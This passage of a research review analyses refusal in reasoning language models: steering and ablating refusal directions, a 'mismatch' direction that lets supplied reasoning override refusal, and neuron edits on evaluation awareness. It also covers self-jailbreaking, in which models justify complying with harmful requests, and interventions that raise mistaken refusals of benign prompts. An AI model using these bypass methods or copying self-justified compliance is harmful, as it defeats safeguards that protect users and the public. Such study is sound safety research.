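| Olmo-3-7B-Think, trained to match its safety analysis to the risk (RAPO) | 17.7% | 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, none | 47.3% | 38.5% |
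| Phi-4-Reasoning, SafePath | 31.9% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, none | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, trained on STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% |

None of the 36 combinations reduced both harmful answers and mistaken refusals. Most reduced harmful answers but increased mistaken refusals, and a few increased both. Phi-4-Reasoning with SafePath refused a larger share of the benign prompts than of the harmful ones. STAR-1 instead made GPT-OSS-20B answer far more harmful prompts, so an intervention's effect depends heavily on the model.

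This is a strict standard for a model like Qwen3-8B, which refused so few benign prompts that its refusal rate could hardly fall further. ThinkSafe reduced the model's harmful answers by 56 percentage points. It also added about 39 points of mistaken refusals, measured on prompts chosen because they tend to provoke them. Some developers would accept that trade-off. The results still support the narrower conclusion that these interventions increase models' caution more reliably than they improve their judgement.

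Training a model on its own reasoning left the outcome about as predictable from the first-token signal as before. STAR-1 and a related method, which use reasoning from other sources, lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average. The decision may have moved later, or this training may only have disturbed the signal the probe relied on.

### Predicting refusal and causing it

A signal can predict refusal without causing it. For example, a model's first activation could represent how blatant a request is. Blatant requests mostly end in refusal, so a probe on that activation would predict refusal well even if the model only decided later, by reasoning about the request. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that a linear probe tests whether information is present, not whether the model uses it.

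Ri and colleagues did not change the first activation, so their probe results can't establish that it determines the outcome. Researchers have also looked for early signals of behaviour other than refusal. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used a difference-in-means probe to test whether a model's answer to a yes/no question could be read before its reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues could often predict before the reasoning whether a model would call an external tool. Steering the model along the direction that predicted this decision changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Where the decision changed, the reasoning often justified the new one. The effect of a predictive signal on a decision can therefore range from slight to dominant.

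Yang, Yu and colleagues provide some of the missing causal evidence about refusal. They compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families by projecting both models' activations onto refusal directions taken from the chat models. The projections were fairly similar while the models read a harmful prompt, but the reasoning model's projection dropped sharply at the first generated token. Some of this difference is expected, because the chat model is starting its reply at that point and the reasoning model is starting to reason. The reasoning models nearly always began with a word such as "Okay", even when they later refused.

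The researchers then changed that token and let the models reason as usual. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Change at the start of the reasoning | Distilled Llama | Distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 49.2 |
| One safety-related word inserted | 4.5 | 20.1 |
| Refusal direction added to the activation | 7.4 | 15.0 |

A single early change thus influenced an answer that came only after all the reasoning. The change may have acted through the reasoning, as the inserted word almost certainly did. The researchers also trained an artificial token, a vector with no corresponding word, to make the models safer. At the end of the prompt, it reduced harmful answers to 2.2% in the Llama model and 4.8% in the Qwen model. With the same kind of token trained for the start of the prompt, 41.9% and 64.9% of answers were harmful, more than with no token. For these models,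 then, the last position before the reasoning strongly affects refusal.

### How far the accounts conflict

The accounts conflict less than it seems from their summaries, partly because they cover different models. Yin and colleagues found the late drop in models that often answer harmful requests. Phi-4-Reasoning, one of Ri and colleagues' four main models, was among those that showed little or no drop. But both studies include the distilled Llama model (Ri and colleagues cover it in an appendix), so the choice of models can't fully explain the conflict.

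For this model and eight others, Ri and colleagues measured the separation between refused and answered prompts at each point in the reasoning, dividing the squared distance between the two groups' average activations by the variation within the groups. The separation was high at the first token, low through the middle and high again at the end. This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' plateau, which is the level of a score rather than a difference between two groups. For example, refused requests and harmful requests that the model answers could score 0.90 and 0.85 on Yin and colleagues' probe in the middle of the reasoning, then 0.90 and 0.30 at the end. Both groups would have a high plateau but would move apart only at the end. One would also expect this pattern if the plateau reflects harm. Varied wording in the reasoning could also lower the separation in the middle by increasing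 the variation within each group.

An early signal can also predict refusal when later heads suppress it. Suppose a model gives five requests early refusal scores of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and refuses when the final score is above 5. If the scores don't change, it refuses four requests. If late heads subtract 3.5 from every score, it refuses only one. In both cases every refused request had a higher early score than every answered one, so the early AUROC is 1. Ri and colleagues' probe predicts which requests are more likely to end in refusal, and Yin and colleagues' heads affect how many do.

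Researchers still disagree about when the outcome is settled during the reasoning. Yin and colleagues describe refusal that lasts until near the end and then fails, while Ri and colleagues describe an outcome that is mostly fixed after a fifth of the text. Deciding between them would require switching off the suppression heads only at the closing tokens, with the reasoning text held constant. A sharp rise in refusals would show that the outcome was still open at the end.

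### Predictions for an edit made with reasoning off

If the early signal causes the outcome, persistence should be near 1, even for an edit that acts only on the prompt. The exceptions would be prompts that the model refuses in one mode and answers in the other, because the edit can change the outcome in only one mode. If the early signal predicts refusal without causing it, we can't infer anything about persistence from a high AUROC.

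Predictions from the late drop are less obvious because they depend on how the suppression works. Suppose an edit adds 2 to the early score of each of the five requests above.

| Invented late effect | Refused before the edit | Refused after the edit | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reasoning off) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |
| Subtracts 3.5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| Multiplies by 0.4 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

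If the heads subtract a fixed amount, the edit keeps its full effect and can even prevent more harmful answers with reasoning on than with it off. If they shrink the whole signal, they shrink the edit too. Yin and colleagues' measurements don't distinguish these cases. Their account supports a firmer prediction about editing the suppression heads themselves. Shorter reasoning produced a smaller drop, so there should be less suppression to remove with reasoning off, and switching off the heads should have a persistence above 1. For the same reason, a researcher who searched for important heads only with reasoning off could easily miss them.

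Yang, Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the boundary between the prompt and the reasoning matters. In the distilled models, an edit that strengthens the refusal signal but stops before the first generated token could lose much of its effect at that boundary, while the same edit extended by one token might keep it. With reasoning off, that token is part of the answer, so the two versions could look equally good until the model reasons.

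## 2026: editing refusal and then letting the model reason

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues had the edited distilled Llama model answer without reasoning, from reasoning it wrote before the edit, and from reasoning it wrote with the edit active. Their experiment comes closer than any other to directly testing whether a refusal edit survives reasoning, but it lacks one comparison that such a test needs.

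### Steering with old reasoning, new reasoning and none

Yang and colleagues computed two difference-in-means directions from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones. One direction came from the end of the prompt and the other from the marker that closes the reasoning. They steered the model away from refusal at every token position, but only one layer at a time. They tested this on 100 other harmful requests, all of which the unsteered model refused after reasoning.

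The researchers first kept the reasoning the model had written without steering and had the steered model write only a new answer. They then removed the reasoning and steered the model again. Next, they let the steered model write both its reasoning and its answer. Finally, they gave the steered model's reasoning to the unsteered model and had it answer.

| Steering direction | Reasoning text | Requests answered, of 100 | Rough 95% range |
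|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0 | – |
| From the end of the prompt | Original | 39 | 30–49 |
| From the end of the reasoning | Original | 43 | 34–53 |
| From the end of the prompt | None | 70 | 60–78 |
| From the end of the prompt | Rewritten under steering | 94 | 88–97 |
| None | Rewritten under steering | 48 | 38–58 |

The paper doesn't report ranges, so those in the table were calculated by treating each group of 100 requests as a random sample. The first row needs no range because a repeat run would give the same refusals. The researchers chose requests that the model refused, and they had it always pick the most probable next token.

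With the prompt-end direction, the ranges for original reasoning, no reasoning and rewritten reasoning don't overlap, so those differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The 39% and 43% results are too close to show that either direction works better.

The ranges don't account for bias from choosing the best layer. Compliance varied with the layer, and the 39% and 43% are the highest rates among the layers tried. The 70% and 94% appear to be as well. Choosing the best layer on the test requests inflates these rates. If all 32 layers had worked equally well and their errors had been independent, the highest rate would have been about 10 points too high on average. The true bias is probably smaller because errors at different layers are likely to be correlated. The bias also affects several conditions, so it should distort the differences between them less than the rates themselves.

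The classifier that judged the replies made mistakes as well. Besides missing 16% of refusals, it misjudged 12% of other replies. If c is the true share of requests answered, the measured share would be:

m = 0.88c + 0.16(1 − c) = 0.16 + 0.72c

Errors at these rates would make differences between conditions look 28% smaller than they are. But the rates can't have been the same in every condition, because a measured share of 94% would then mean that the model had answered 108% of the requests, which is impossible. The researchers checked only 50 replies, so their estimates of the error rates are rough.

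### Whether the edit survived

Persistence is an edit's effect with reasoning on divided by its effect with reasoning off. We assume for now that the unsteered model would also have refused every request without reasoning. Persistence is then 39/70, or 0.56, with the original reasoning, and 94/70, or 1.34, with the rewritten reasoning (rough 95% range 1.2 to 1.5). The edit therefore loses over two fifths of its effect when the reasoning was written before it was applied, but gains about a third when it can also shape the reasoning.

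The higher figure is the relevant one for ordinary use, because when someone edits a model and then turns reasoning on, the model writes its reasoning with the edit active. The lower figure would matter for a safeguard that starts steering partway through a response, for example after a monitor detects harmful content in the reasoning. But Yang and colleagues steered only away from refusal, so we don't know whether steering towards refusal would meet the same resistance.

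Both figures depend on the assumption about the unsteered model without reasoning, because Yang and colleagues did not report how often it complied. Even without steering, the model might have answered some of the requests once its reasoning was removed. The test included only requests that the model refused after reasoning, so any change could only have increased compliance. The next table shows how the results would change.

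| Answered without steering or reasoning (assumed) | Effect of steering without reasoning | Persistence, original reasoning | Persistence, rewritten reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 70 points | 0.56 | 1.34 |
| 15 of 100 | 55 points | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| 30 of 100 | 40 points | 0.98 | 2.35 |

If the unsteered model had answered 31 requests without reasoning, steering would have had the same 39-point effect as it did with the original reasoning, and there would be no evidence that this reasoning had weakened the edit. In the models Ri and colleagues studied, switching reasoning on or off changed the majority decision for 3% to 30% of prompts, so 31 seems high but not impossible. The difference between 39% and 70% is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that reasoning counteracts the edit.

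The result for rewritten reasoning doesn't have this weakness, because any compliance without steering would shrink the effect in the denominator, which could only raise persistence above 1.34. Reasoning therefore did not protect this model against an edit that stayed active while it reasoned.

It is less clear that this counts as an edit fitted with reasoning off. An activation at the end of the prompt can't depend on whether reasoning follows, because a transformer doesn't use later tokens to process earlier ones. The direction would therefore be the same in both modes if the prompts were identical up to that token. But the researchers selected the harmful requests by how the model responded after reasoning, and they chose the best layer separately for at least some conditions. Someone who could test only with reasoning off might have selected different requests and a different layer.

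### Why the model didn't refuse again

Zhao and colleagues had found that chat models can still recognise harm after fine-tuning weakens refusal, so one might have expected reasoning to restore refusal. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a chat model that answers without reasoning. The model's refusal rate fell from 25% to 0%, but its score on moral judgements barely changed (0.73 against 0.75).

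Yang and colleagues' steered model refused only 6 of the 100 requests after writing new reasoning. One explanation is that the model still recognised the harm but no longer acted on it. Another is that steering also weakened this recognition, since the direction may represent harmfulness as well as refusal. If the requests then seemed harmless to the model, it would have had little reason to object to them in its reasoning.

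The reasoning texts might help decide between these explanations. Yang and colleagues noticed that the steered reasoning left out the ethical objections that the unsteered reasoning stressed. They did not check whether this held for every request, or whether removing the objections from the unsteered reasoning would have made the model answer. If the steered model often wrote that a request was harmful and then answered anyway, the first explanation would be more likely.

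### Two causal paths

An edit can affect the decision through the activations that the model computes when it answers, or through the words that it wrote beforehand:

edit → activations → refusal or answer
edit → reasoning text → refusal or answer

Four of Yang and colleagues' conditions vary these separately. The table gives the number of requests answered out of 100.

| | Original reasoning | Reasoning rewritten under steering |
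|---|---|---|
| No steering during the answer | 0 | 48 |
| Steering during the answer | 39 | 94 |

Each path has an effect. Steering changed the outcome of 39 requests when the reasoning text stayed the same, and the rewritten text changed the outcome of 48 when an unsteered model read it.

To see how much of the total effect passes through each path, let A(s, t) be the number of requests answered, where s is 1 if the model is steered as it answers and t is 1 if the text is the rewritten one. The total effect is A(1, 1) − A(0, 0), or 94 points. We can add the steering first and then change the text, or do it the other way round:

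94 = [A(1, 0) − A(0, 0)] + [A(1, 1) − A(1, 0)] = 39 + 55
94 = [A(0, 1) − A(0, 0)] + [A(1, 1) − A(0, 1)] = 48 + 46

The reasoning text accounts for 55 points in the first calculation and 48 in the second, so between 51% and 59% of the effect passes through it. The true share could lie outside that range because of sampling error and because different conditions may have used different layers.

The two paths also seem to reinforce each other. If steering and rewritten text acted independently, together they would have produced about 68 answers (1 − 0.61 × 0.52 = 0.68), but the measured number was 94. If those 94 include every request the model answered after only one change, then between 48 and 87 of them needed just one change, depending on how far the two groups overlapped. The other 7 to 46 would have needed both, because either the original text or the unsteered activations would have been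 enough for a refusal.

Yang and colleagues conclude that activations and reasoning text jointly encode refusal. Their results support this for the distilled Llama model, but they don't locate the activations that matter. The steering was applied at every token position, including the tokens of the fixed reasoning, so it changed how the model processed the reasoning without changing the words. This separates the effect of the words from that of the activations, but not the effect of activations at one position from that of activations at another.

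The result is also harder to interpret because the original reasoning did not always argue for refusal. An appendix shows that the model sometimes worked out how to fulfil a harmful request and then declined. In the published example where steering overcame the original reasoning, most of that reasoning was about carrying out the request, with only a short passage on its consequences. Steering might mainly have changed the outcome where the reasoning already leaned towards answering, in which case its effect on reasoning that argued firmly for refusal could be well below 39%. Sorting the 100 original texts by whether they end with a decision to decline would test this.

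Yang and colleagues suggest a defence in which a monitor would detect a refusal signal in the activations and suppress the reasoning that could override it. Removing the reasoning reduced the steered model's compliance with harmful requests from 94% to 70%. But a model with that compliance rate is still unsafe, and steering might also weaken the signal that the monitor needs to detect.

### A signal that links reasoning to the answer

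OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, unlike the distilled Llama model, learned to reason about a safety policy, so their reasoning text and activations could interact differently. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* examines this interaction in GPT-OSS-120B, using steering and reasoning text supplied by the researchers.

Steering along the study's refusal direction made the model deliberate endlessly. Yamaguchi and colleagues saw a similar failure in the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, where removing a refusal direction left many reasoning texts unfinished. A test with reasoning off could not reveal this problem, because the model would produce no reasoning. The failure also makes it hard to define what it means for an intervention to persist, since a response that never ends is neither a refusal nor an answer.

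The mismatch direction, the study's name for the direction that represents how well the reasoning fits the prompt, seems to control how strongly the reasoning influences the answer. Steering one way made the model comply abruptly, and steering the other way produced self-doubt and repeated loops in the reasoning. For some harmful requests, the model refused when the researchers used either supplied harmless reasoning or mismatch steering alone, but answered when they used both. The combination caused less unwanted damage than steering along the refusal direction. It also led the model to carry out harmful tasks in AgentHarm, where a model uses simulated tools.

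A simple formula shows how two changes can work together when neither works alone. Let a be the push towards refusal from the request itself, t the push from the reasoning text and g the weight that the answer gives to that text. The model refuses if

a + g × t > 0

Suppose a = 3, g = 1 and t = 2, so the total, a + gt, is 5. Replacing the text with harmless reasoning might change t to −2, which lowers the total to 3 − 2 = 1, still a refusal. Raising g to 2 with the original text gives 3 + 4 = 7. With both changes, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and the model answers.

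In the study's interpretation, the mismatch direction is roughly a gate that determines whether reasoning can override an earlier signal of harm. The abrupt compliance doesn't fit this perfectly, because a gate that only raised the weight of the reasoning should make refusals firmer whenever the reasoning favours refusal. Either the model's reasoning already favoured compliance in those cases, or steering along the mismatch direction also promotes compliance in some other way.

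In Reblitz-Richardson's smaller experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, supplied reasoning alone reversed six of ten firm refusals. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding above, because six out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 31% to 83%, and the four requests that the model still refused might have needed a second change.

If GPT-OSS-120B does have a gate of this kind, whether an edit persists would depend on how the gate is set. An edit fitted with reasoning off would mostly change a, because there is no reasoning text to weigh. Once the model reasons, the edit competes with g × t, and it could lose its effect if the reasoning strongly favors the opposite response, or keep it if the edit also changes what the model writes. Yang and colleagues found both patterns in the distilled Llama model, but nobody has shown that this model has a mismatch direction.

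### Neuron edits in QwQ-32B

An edit might also change refusal by removing one kind of statement from the reasoning. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied statements in which a model writes that its developers or users may be testing it. Earlier studies found that models refuse more often when they write such statements. In some of those studies, refusals fell when researchers steered models away from recognising tests, but the steering could have affected refusal directly.

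Feng and colleagues worked mainly with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. For each of the model's roughly 1.8 million MLP neurons, they compared activation in sentences about being tested with activation in the rest of the same reasoning texts. They ranked the neurons by the size of this difference and edited between 1,000 and 30,000 of them at a time. They fixed each edited neuron at its average value outside the sentences about being tested, and kept it there throughout the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

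Editing 5,000 neurons nearly eliminated statements about tests. Refusals fell further as the researchers edited more neurons. Scores on science questions, mathematics and instruction following showed no large decline, but with two runs of about 100 questions per test, the researchers could have missed a small decline.

To find out whether the missing statements about being tested caused the drop in refusals, the researchers selected about 400 questions per run, across three runs, where the model had made no such statement before or after the edit. With 30,000 neurons edited, the refusal rate on these questions still fell from 56.5% to 46.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons, spread across the layers in the same way, lowered it only to 54.5%. About 8 points of the drop therefore seem specific to the selected neurons, and missing statements can't explain them because there were none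 to remove.

The test rules out one kind of text, but other changes in the reasoning could still be the cause. The edited model could have written fewer ethical objections or spent more of its reasoning on how to fulfil a request.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect refusal by writing along a refusal direction. They applied directional ablation to Δ, the change that the edit makes to an MLP layer's output, using the refusal direction at that layer:

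Δ′ = Δ − (r̂ · Δ) r̂

The modified edit leaves that layer's original contribution to the refusal direction in place and keeps the rest of the change. Any difference in refusal between the full and modified edits must come from the component along r̂.

On a benchmark of 440 harmful requests, the full edit to 10,000 neurons reduced refusal from 59.7% to 54.0%, while the modified edit reduced it to 57.3%. The refusal component so accounts for a little over half of the 5.7-point drop (95% interval 35% to 83%). Across the three edit sizes, its share was 48% to 57%. The loss of statements about tests accounted for 4% to 10%, with intervals that include zero. The remaining 39% to 47% could come from weaker unspoken recognition of the test or from other internal changes.

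The analysis of the refusal component and the statements about tests doesn't separate the edit's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning text. The edit acts on every token of the reasoning, so a change along the refusal direction can alter what the model writes, which can then alter the answer. One of the paper's examples seems to show this. After the full edit, the model's reasoning moved straight to carrying out a harmful task, while after the modified edit, it contained objections to the task and the conclusion that the model should refuse. To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues would have to give the unedited model the reasoning written by the edited one, as Yang and colleagues did.

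In a further experiment, the researchers took 108 reasoning texts that mentioned a possible test, kept each one up to the end of the first sentence that did so, and edited the model only from that point on. Without the edit, 95.6% of the continuations ended in refusal, and the edit lowered this by at most 2.2 percentage points. Feng and colleagues say that refusal was too close to its ceiling for the experiment to detect a small effect. The rate had plenty of room to fall, but the model may refuse these requests so firmly that a moderate edit can't change the result.

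The effect could also be small because text written before an edit makes the edit less effective, as it may have done in the distilled Llama model. But the model had also processed the prompt without the edit, so either the prompt or the text could be the cause.

Feng and colleagues tested QwQ-32B only with reasoning on, so their results don't give a persistence value.

### Edits fitted with reasoning off

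No published study appears to have fitted a refusal direction or weight edit with reasoning off and then measured its effect with reasoning both off and on. Yang and colleagues come close, but their model had no official setting for turning reasoning off, and they didn't report results for the unsteered model without reasoning. A complete test on a hybrid model such as Qwen3-8B could also involve swapping reasoning texts between the edited and unedited models, to separate the edit's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning.

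Such a test would need a fairly large sample. In the invented example used earlier, 100 separate prompts for each rate gave a persistence of 0.4, plus or minus about 0.4. That margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1,600 prompts for each rate, or usually fewer if every condition used the same prompts.

The most direct evidence comes from editing a property other than refusal. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) steered how far a model relies on user claims it can't check. They trained their steering vectors on pairs of helpful replies in which only one reply depended on such a claim. Adding the vectors made the trusting reply more likely, and subtracting them made the distrustful one more likely. Neither reply was a refusal, so the vectors aren't a refusal direction, though they may overlap with one.

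In the main experiments, the models ran with reasoning off. For the agent tasks, the researchers added steering vectors only to user messages and tool outputs. They then repeated the test on Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, without steering the reasoning tokens. Steering still changed how often the model refused harmful tasks in AgentHarm.

At least in this model, then, an edit that acts only on what the model reads can affect refusal even after the model has reasoned. The steered tokens may have influenced the answer directly through attention, or indirectly by changing the reasoning text. In these tasks, the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the steered output and reasons again, so the edit can affect it again each time a tool returns something. A single question with a single stretch of reasoning would be a stricter test.

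Reasoning also seemed to reduce the side effects. Steering lowered the score on benign tasks by 14.6 points with reasoning off and by 5.0 points with it on, so the side effect had a persistence of 0.34. Researchers who test an edit only with reasoning off could therefore overestimate how much it harms performance on benign tasks.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports a related result outside refusal. The study steered models with emotions such as fear and measured how they chose between risky options. In one comparison on Qwen3-4B, limiting the steering to the reasoning changed some details but did not reliably reduce the overall shift in behaviour. Editing the reasoning alone can thus have much of the effect of editing both the reasoning and the answer, although the comparison used only one, fairly strong, level of steering.

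The effect in that experiment may not have passed through the words, because the model's attention heads could still draw on the steered activations at the reasoning tokens when it wrote its answer. Yang and colleagues removed this possibility by giving the rewritten text to a model that had never been steered on that request. With only the words, compliance was 48%, about half of what it had been with the steering active.

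The evidence on weight edits is indirect. A model with edited weights always writes its reasoning under the edit's influence, so the closest of Yang and colleagues' conditions is the one with rewritten reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated refusal directions in four reasoning models, which is equivalent to a weight edit. Both results suggest that a weight edit that removes a refusal direction would keep much of its effect once the model reasons. They are weaker evidence about edits meant to strengthen refusal, because both experiments weakened it.

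## 2025 and 2026: safety training in one mode, tested in the other

A developer can train a hybrid model on replies from only one mode, but the training changes weights that both modes use. The effect on the other mode may be weaker, stronger, or even the opposite.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found opposite effects when they trained Llama-3-8B to classify text as safe or unsafe. A developer could use this kind of classifier to filter requests to another model and that model's replies. The classifier labels text but doesn't refuse requests, so the study shows how training can carry over between modes but not where refusal arises.

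### A classifier that improved in only one mode

The classifier gave its label immediately with reasoning off, and wrote out its reasons first with reasoning on. In both modes, the researchers scored each text by the probability the model gave to the label "Unsafe". A filter based on this score blocks every text above some threshold. Because blocking many harmless requests would drive users away, the researchers raised the threshold until the classifier flagged at most 1% of the safe texts, then measured recall, the share of unsafe texts it still caught. For example, if there are 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe texts, at most 10 safe ones may score above the threshold, and if 400 unsafe ones also do, recall is 40%.

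The table gives weighted averages over nine test sets, in percent, before and after training.

| Measure | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Recall with at most 1% false alarms | 31.8 → 40.0 | 29.5 → 13.8 |
| Recall with at most 5% false alarms | 57.4 → 62.6 | 55.1 → 46.0 |
| Accuracy at the default threshold | 80.0 → 76.9 | 77.7 → 80.6 |

At the strict limit, training raised recall by 8.2 points with reasoning off and lowered it by 15.7 points with reasoning on, a persistence of −1.9. Accuracy fell with reasoning off and rose with reasoning on, so someone who looked only at accuracy would reach the opposite conclusion about which mode training helped and which it harmed.

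All of the roughly 128,000 training examples included written reasoning, but recall at the strict limit fell with reasoning on and rose with reasoning off.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the fall to overconfidence. With reasoning on, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for texts the classifier got wrong. With reasoning off, more scores lay in between, including many for texts it got wrong. If a classifier gives some safe texts a score of 0.99, the threshold must rise above 0.99 to let them through, which also lets through many unsafe texts. On two of the nine test sets, recall with reasoning on fell to zero at the strict limit.

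The researchers also tracked how the score changed while a model reasoned. In one example, the probability of "Unsafe" for a safe text rose from 9% to 99%. The average score also rose steadily, but it covered only safe texts that the model ended up labelling unsafe. Those scores had to finish above 0.5, so some rise was guaranteed. The distribution of scores across all texts is better evidence of overconfidence.

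Training can also help in both modes. The study includes models trained to detect whether an answer goes beyond the documents it should rely on. At the strict limit, the smaller of these had recall 17.5 points higher than the untrained Llama model with reasoning off and 14.5 points higher with it on, a persistence of 0.83.

Most studies of refusal count how often a model refuses at whatever cutoff it applies, a measure closer to the table's accuracy row than to its recall rows. A stricter test would compare the modes at the same rate of mistaken refusals, but it would require a score for each request, not just a count of refusals.

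### Reasoning that returns after training with it off

Training can also strengthen a model's tendency to reason when reasoning is off. Wang and colleagues had already found that Qwen3 models often reason in their answers in this mode. Two studies from autumn 2026 trained hybrid models on mathematics with reasoning off, and estimated that much of the improvement came from the models behaving more as they did with reasoning on. Both studies call this thinking leakage.

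In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and MiniCPM4.1-8B using reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on worked solutions, and a method in which the model learns from its own outputs. They tested the models on 120 competition problems, with 16 answers per problem.

To measure the drift, they first computed a difference-in-means direction from the untrained model's activations as it wrote its responses:

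v = (mean activation, reasoning on) − (mean activation, reasoning off)

They then measured how far training had moved the reasoning-off activations along this direction. If m₀ and m₁ are the mean activations with reasoning off before and after training,

drift = v̂ · (m₁ − m₀) / |v|

The drift is 0 if the activations haven't moved along v, and 1 if they have moved as far as the original gap between the two modes. To reverse it, the researchers subtracted the same amount at one layer while the trained model wrote its response:

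x′ = x − drift × v

This is steering with α equal to minus the drift. It returns the average position along v to where it was before training, but leaves the trained weights alone. The share of the gain that depends on the drift is then

share = (accuracy after training − accuracy with drift reversed) / (accuracy after training − accuracy before training)

Suppose training raises accuracy from 20% to 45% and reversing the drift lowers it to 30%. The model has lost 15 of the 25 points it gained, a share of 60%.

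Liu and Honavar tested fifteen checkpoints, or saved versions of the models. Nine had both improved and drifted towards the reasoning mode, and in those nine, reversing the drift removed 42% to 79% of the gain.

The same correction raised accuracy in two checkpoints that had drifted away from the reasoning mode and lost accuracy. Steering along a random direction had almost no effect. These results make it unlikely that the correction simply damaged the models. The correction did make their responses more repetitive, but 91% of the accuracy loss remained when the researchers counted only responses that ended normally.

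Steering also worked in the opposite direction. Adding v to the untrained models raised accuracy by 92% to 110% of the gain seen in the best trained checkpoint. The researchers tried five strengths and reported the best one, which probably makes the match look a little closer than it was, but most of the gain was still available without training.

### A second estimate of the drift

The responses in the two modes contained different words, so Liu and Honavar's direction partly reflects the text. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, avoided this by having the model read the same response after a reasoning-on prompt and after a reasoning-off prompt. They also measured the drift on fixed responses, so any change had to come from the weights.

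They trained three Qwen3 models with reasoning off, rewarding correct final answers. The drift reached 0.56 in the 8B model, 0.40 in the 4B model and 0.21 in the 1.7B model. As the 8B model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, its average response grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words and phrases such as "wait" became ten times as common.

To reverse the drift in the 8B model, the researchers used eight directions at each layer that captured the difference between the modes. At every token, they replaced the trained model's component along these directions with the component that the original model computed for the same text. If the columns of Q are the eight directions, each of length one and perpendicular to the others, the operation is

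x′ = x + QQᵀ(x_original − x)

This lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9%, so the change removed 75% of the gain. Replacing the eight directions that captured the most variation in the activations overall removed 22%, and replacing eight random ones removed essentially nothing. The 75% is a rough estimate because there were only 180 responses per condition. Its 95% range is about 40% to 110% if the responses are treated as independent.

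Zhu and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that keep the model in its reasoning-off mode. In Qwen3, the prompts for the two modes differ only in the empty reasoning span, so the difference must come through the heads that attend to this span. The researchers blocked attention to the span in the 5% of heads that attended to it most, which moved the original 8B model's activations 78% of the way to the reasoning mode. Blocking random heads moved them 3%. Training changed the activations largely through some of the same heads.

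This suggests another interpretation of what Yan and colleagues called refusal heads, which they selected for attending to the empty span. Some of these heads may mainly signal that the model should answer without reasoning. If so, blocking them could lower a refusal probe's score by making the model act as if reasoning were on. However, they may not overlap much with the three heads that accounted for most of the training effect in Qwen3-4B. Those three were near the middle of the model, while Yan and colleagues found theirs mostly in the lower layers.

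### What leakage could mean for refusal training

Both leakage studies tested their models on competition mathematics, so the 42% to 79% result is not direct evidence about refusal. The drift may also depend on what the training rewards. Zhu and colleagues found that correct answers were slightly more like the model's own reasoning than wrong answers to the same question were. A single training step that rewarded correct answers moved the model towards its reasoning mode, but a step with the same rewards shuffled among the answers did not. Refusal training often rewards replies of one or two sentences, which might cause no drift or move the model away from its reasoning mode. Rewarding the model for weighing up borderline requests carefully would be more likely to bring reasoning back.

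If safety training did cause such a drift, it would distort persistence. The model would reason somewhat even with reasoning off, so the two modes would behave more alike. That would move persistence towards 1 whether or not the training still worked with reasoning back on. In Qwen3-8B, Liu and Honavar found that reinforcement learning more than halved the distance between the two modes' average activations. The reasoning-off average moved by 66% of the original distance and the reasoning-on average by 10%.

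A researcher who trains a hybrid model to refuse with reasoning off and then tests it in both modes therefore needs to check how much it reasons in each. A simple first check is to compare the length of its reasoning-off replies before and after training. If training has caused the model to reason even with reasoning off, reversing that drift and measuring refusals again would show whether they depend on the reasoning.

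Leakage could also weaken refusal in a model that had no safety training during this stage. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3 models gave more harmful answers with reasoning on, so training that makes the reasoning-off mode more like the reasoning mode might cause some of the same increase there. This would fit their finding that training Qwen3-4B on mathematics raised its rate of harmful answers and weakened the refusal signal in the empty span. It is a conjecture, because other changes from the training could have had the same effect.

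### Harmless training and arguments for complying

Training on mathematics or code can lead a model to reason its way into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 313 harmful requests. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. Yong and Bach set the threshold for a harmful answer at 2 on a five-point scale, while Yan and colleagues used 3, so the rates in the two studies aren't comparable.

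The reasoning often included a statement that the request was harmful or illegal, followed by a justification for helping anyway. The justification might be that the user had a legitimate purpose or that the question was hypothetical, although nothing in the prompt suggested either. The training data of one model, s1.1, contained none of the phrases common in these justifications. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the same requests, they still labelled 95% to 99% as unsafe.

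At least one of these arguments appeared in the reasoning before 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so they can't explain the rest. An experiment on s1.1-7B suggests another cause. The researchers computed a direction for compliance in its base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared the two models' activations at the last token of each harmful prompt. The base model's activations pointed away from compliance, while those of s1.1-7B pointed towards it. Training had therefore made s1.1-7B more inclined to comply, and this inclination was present before it wrote any reasoning.

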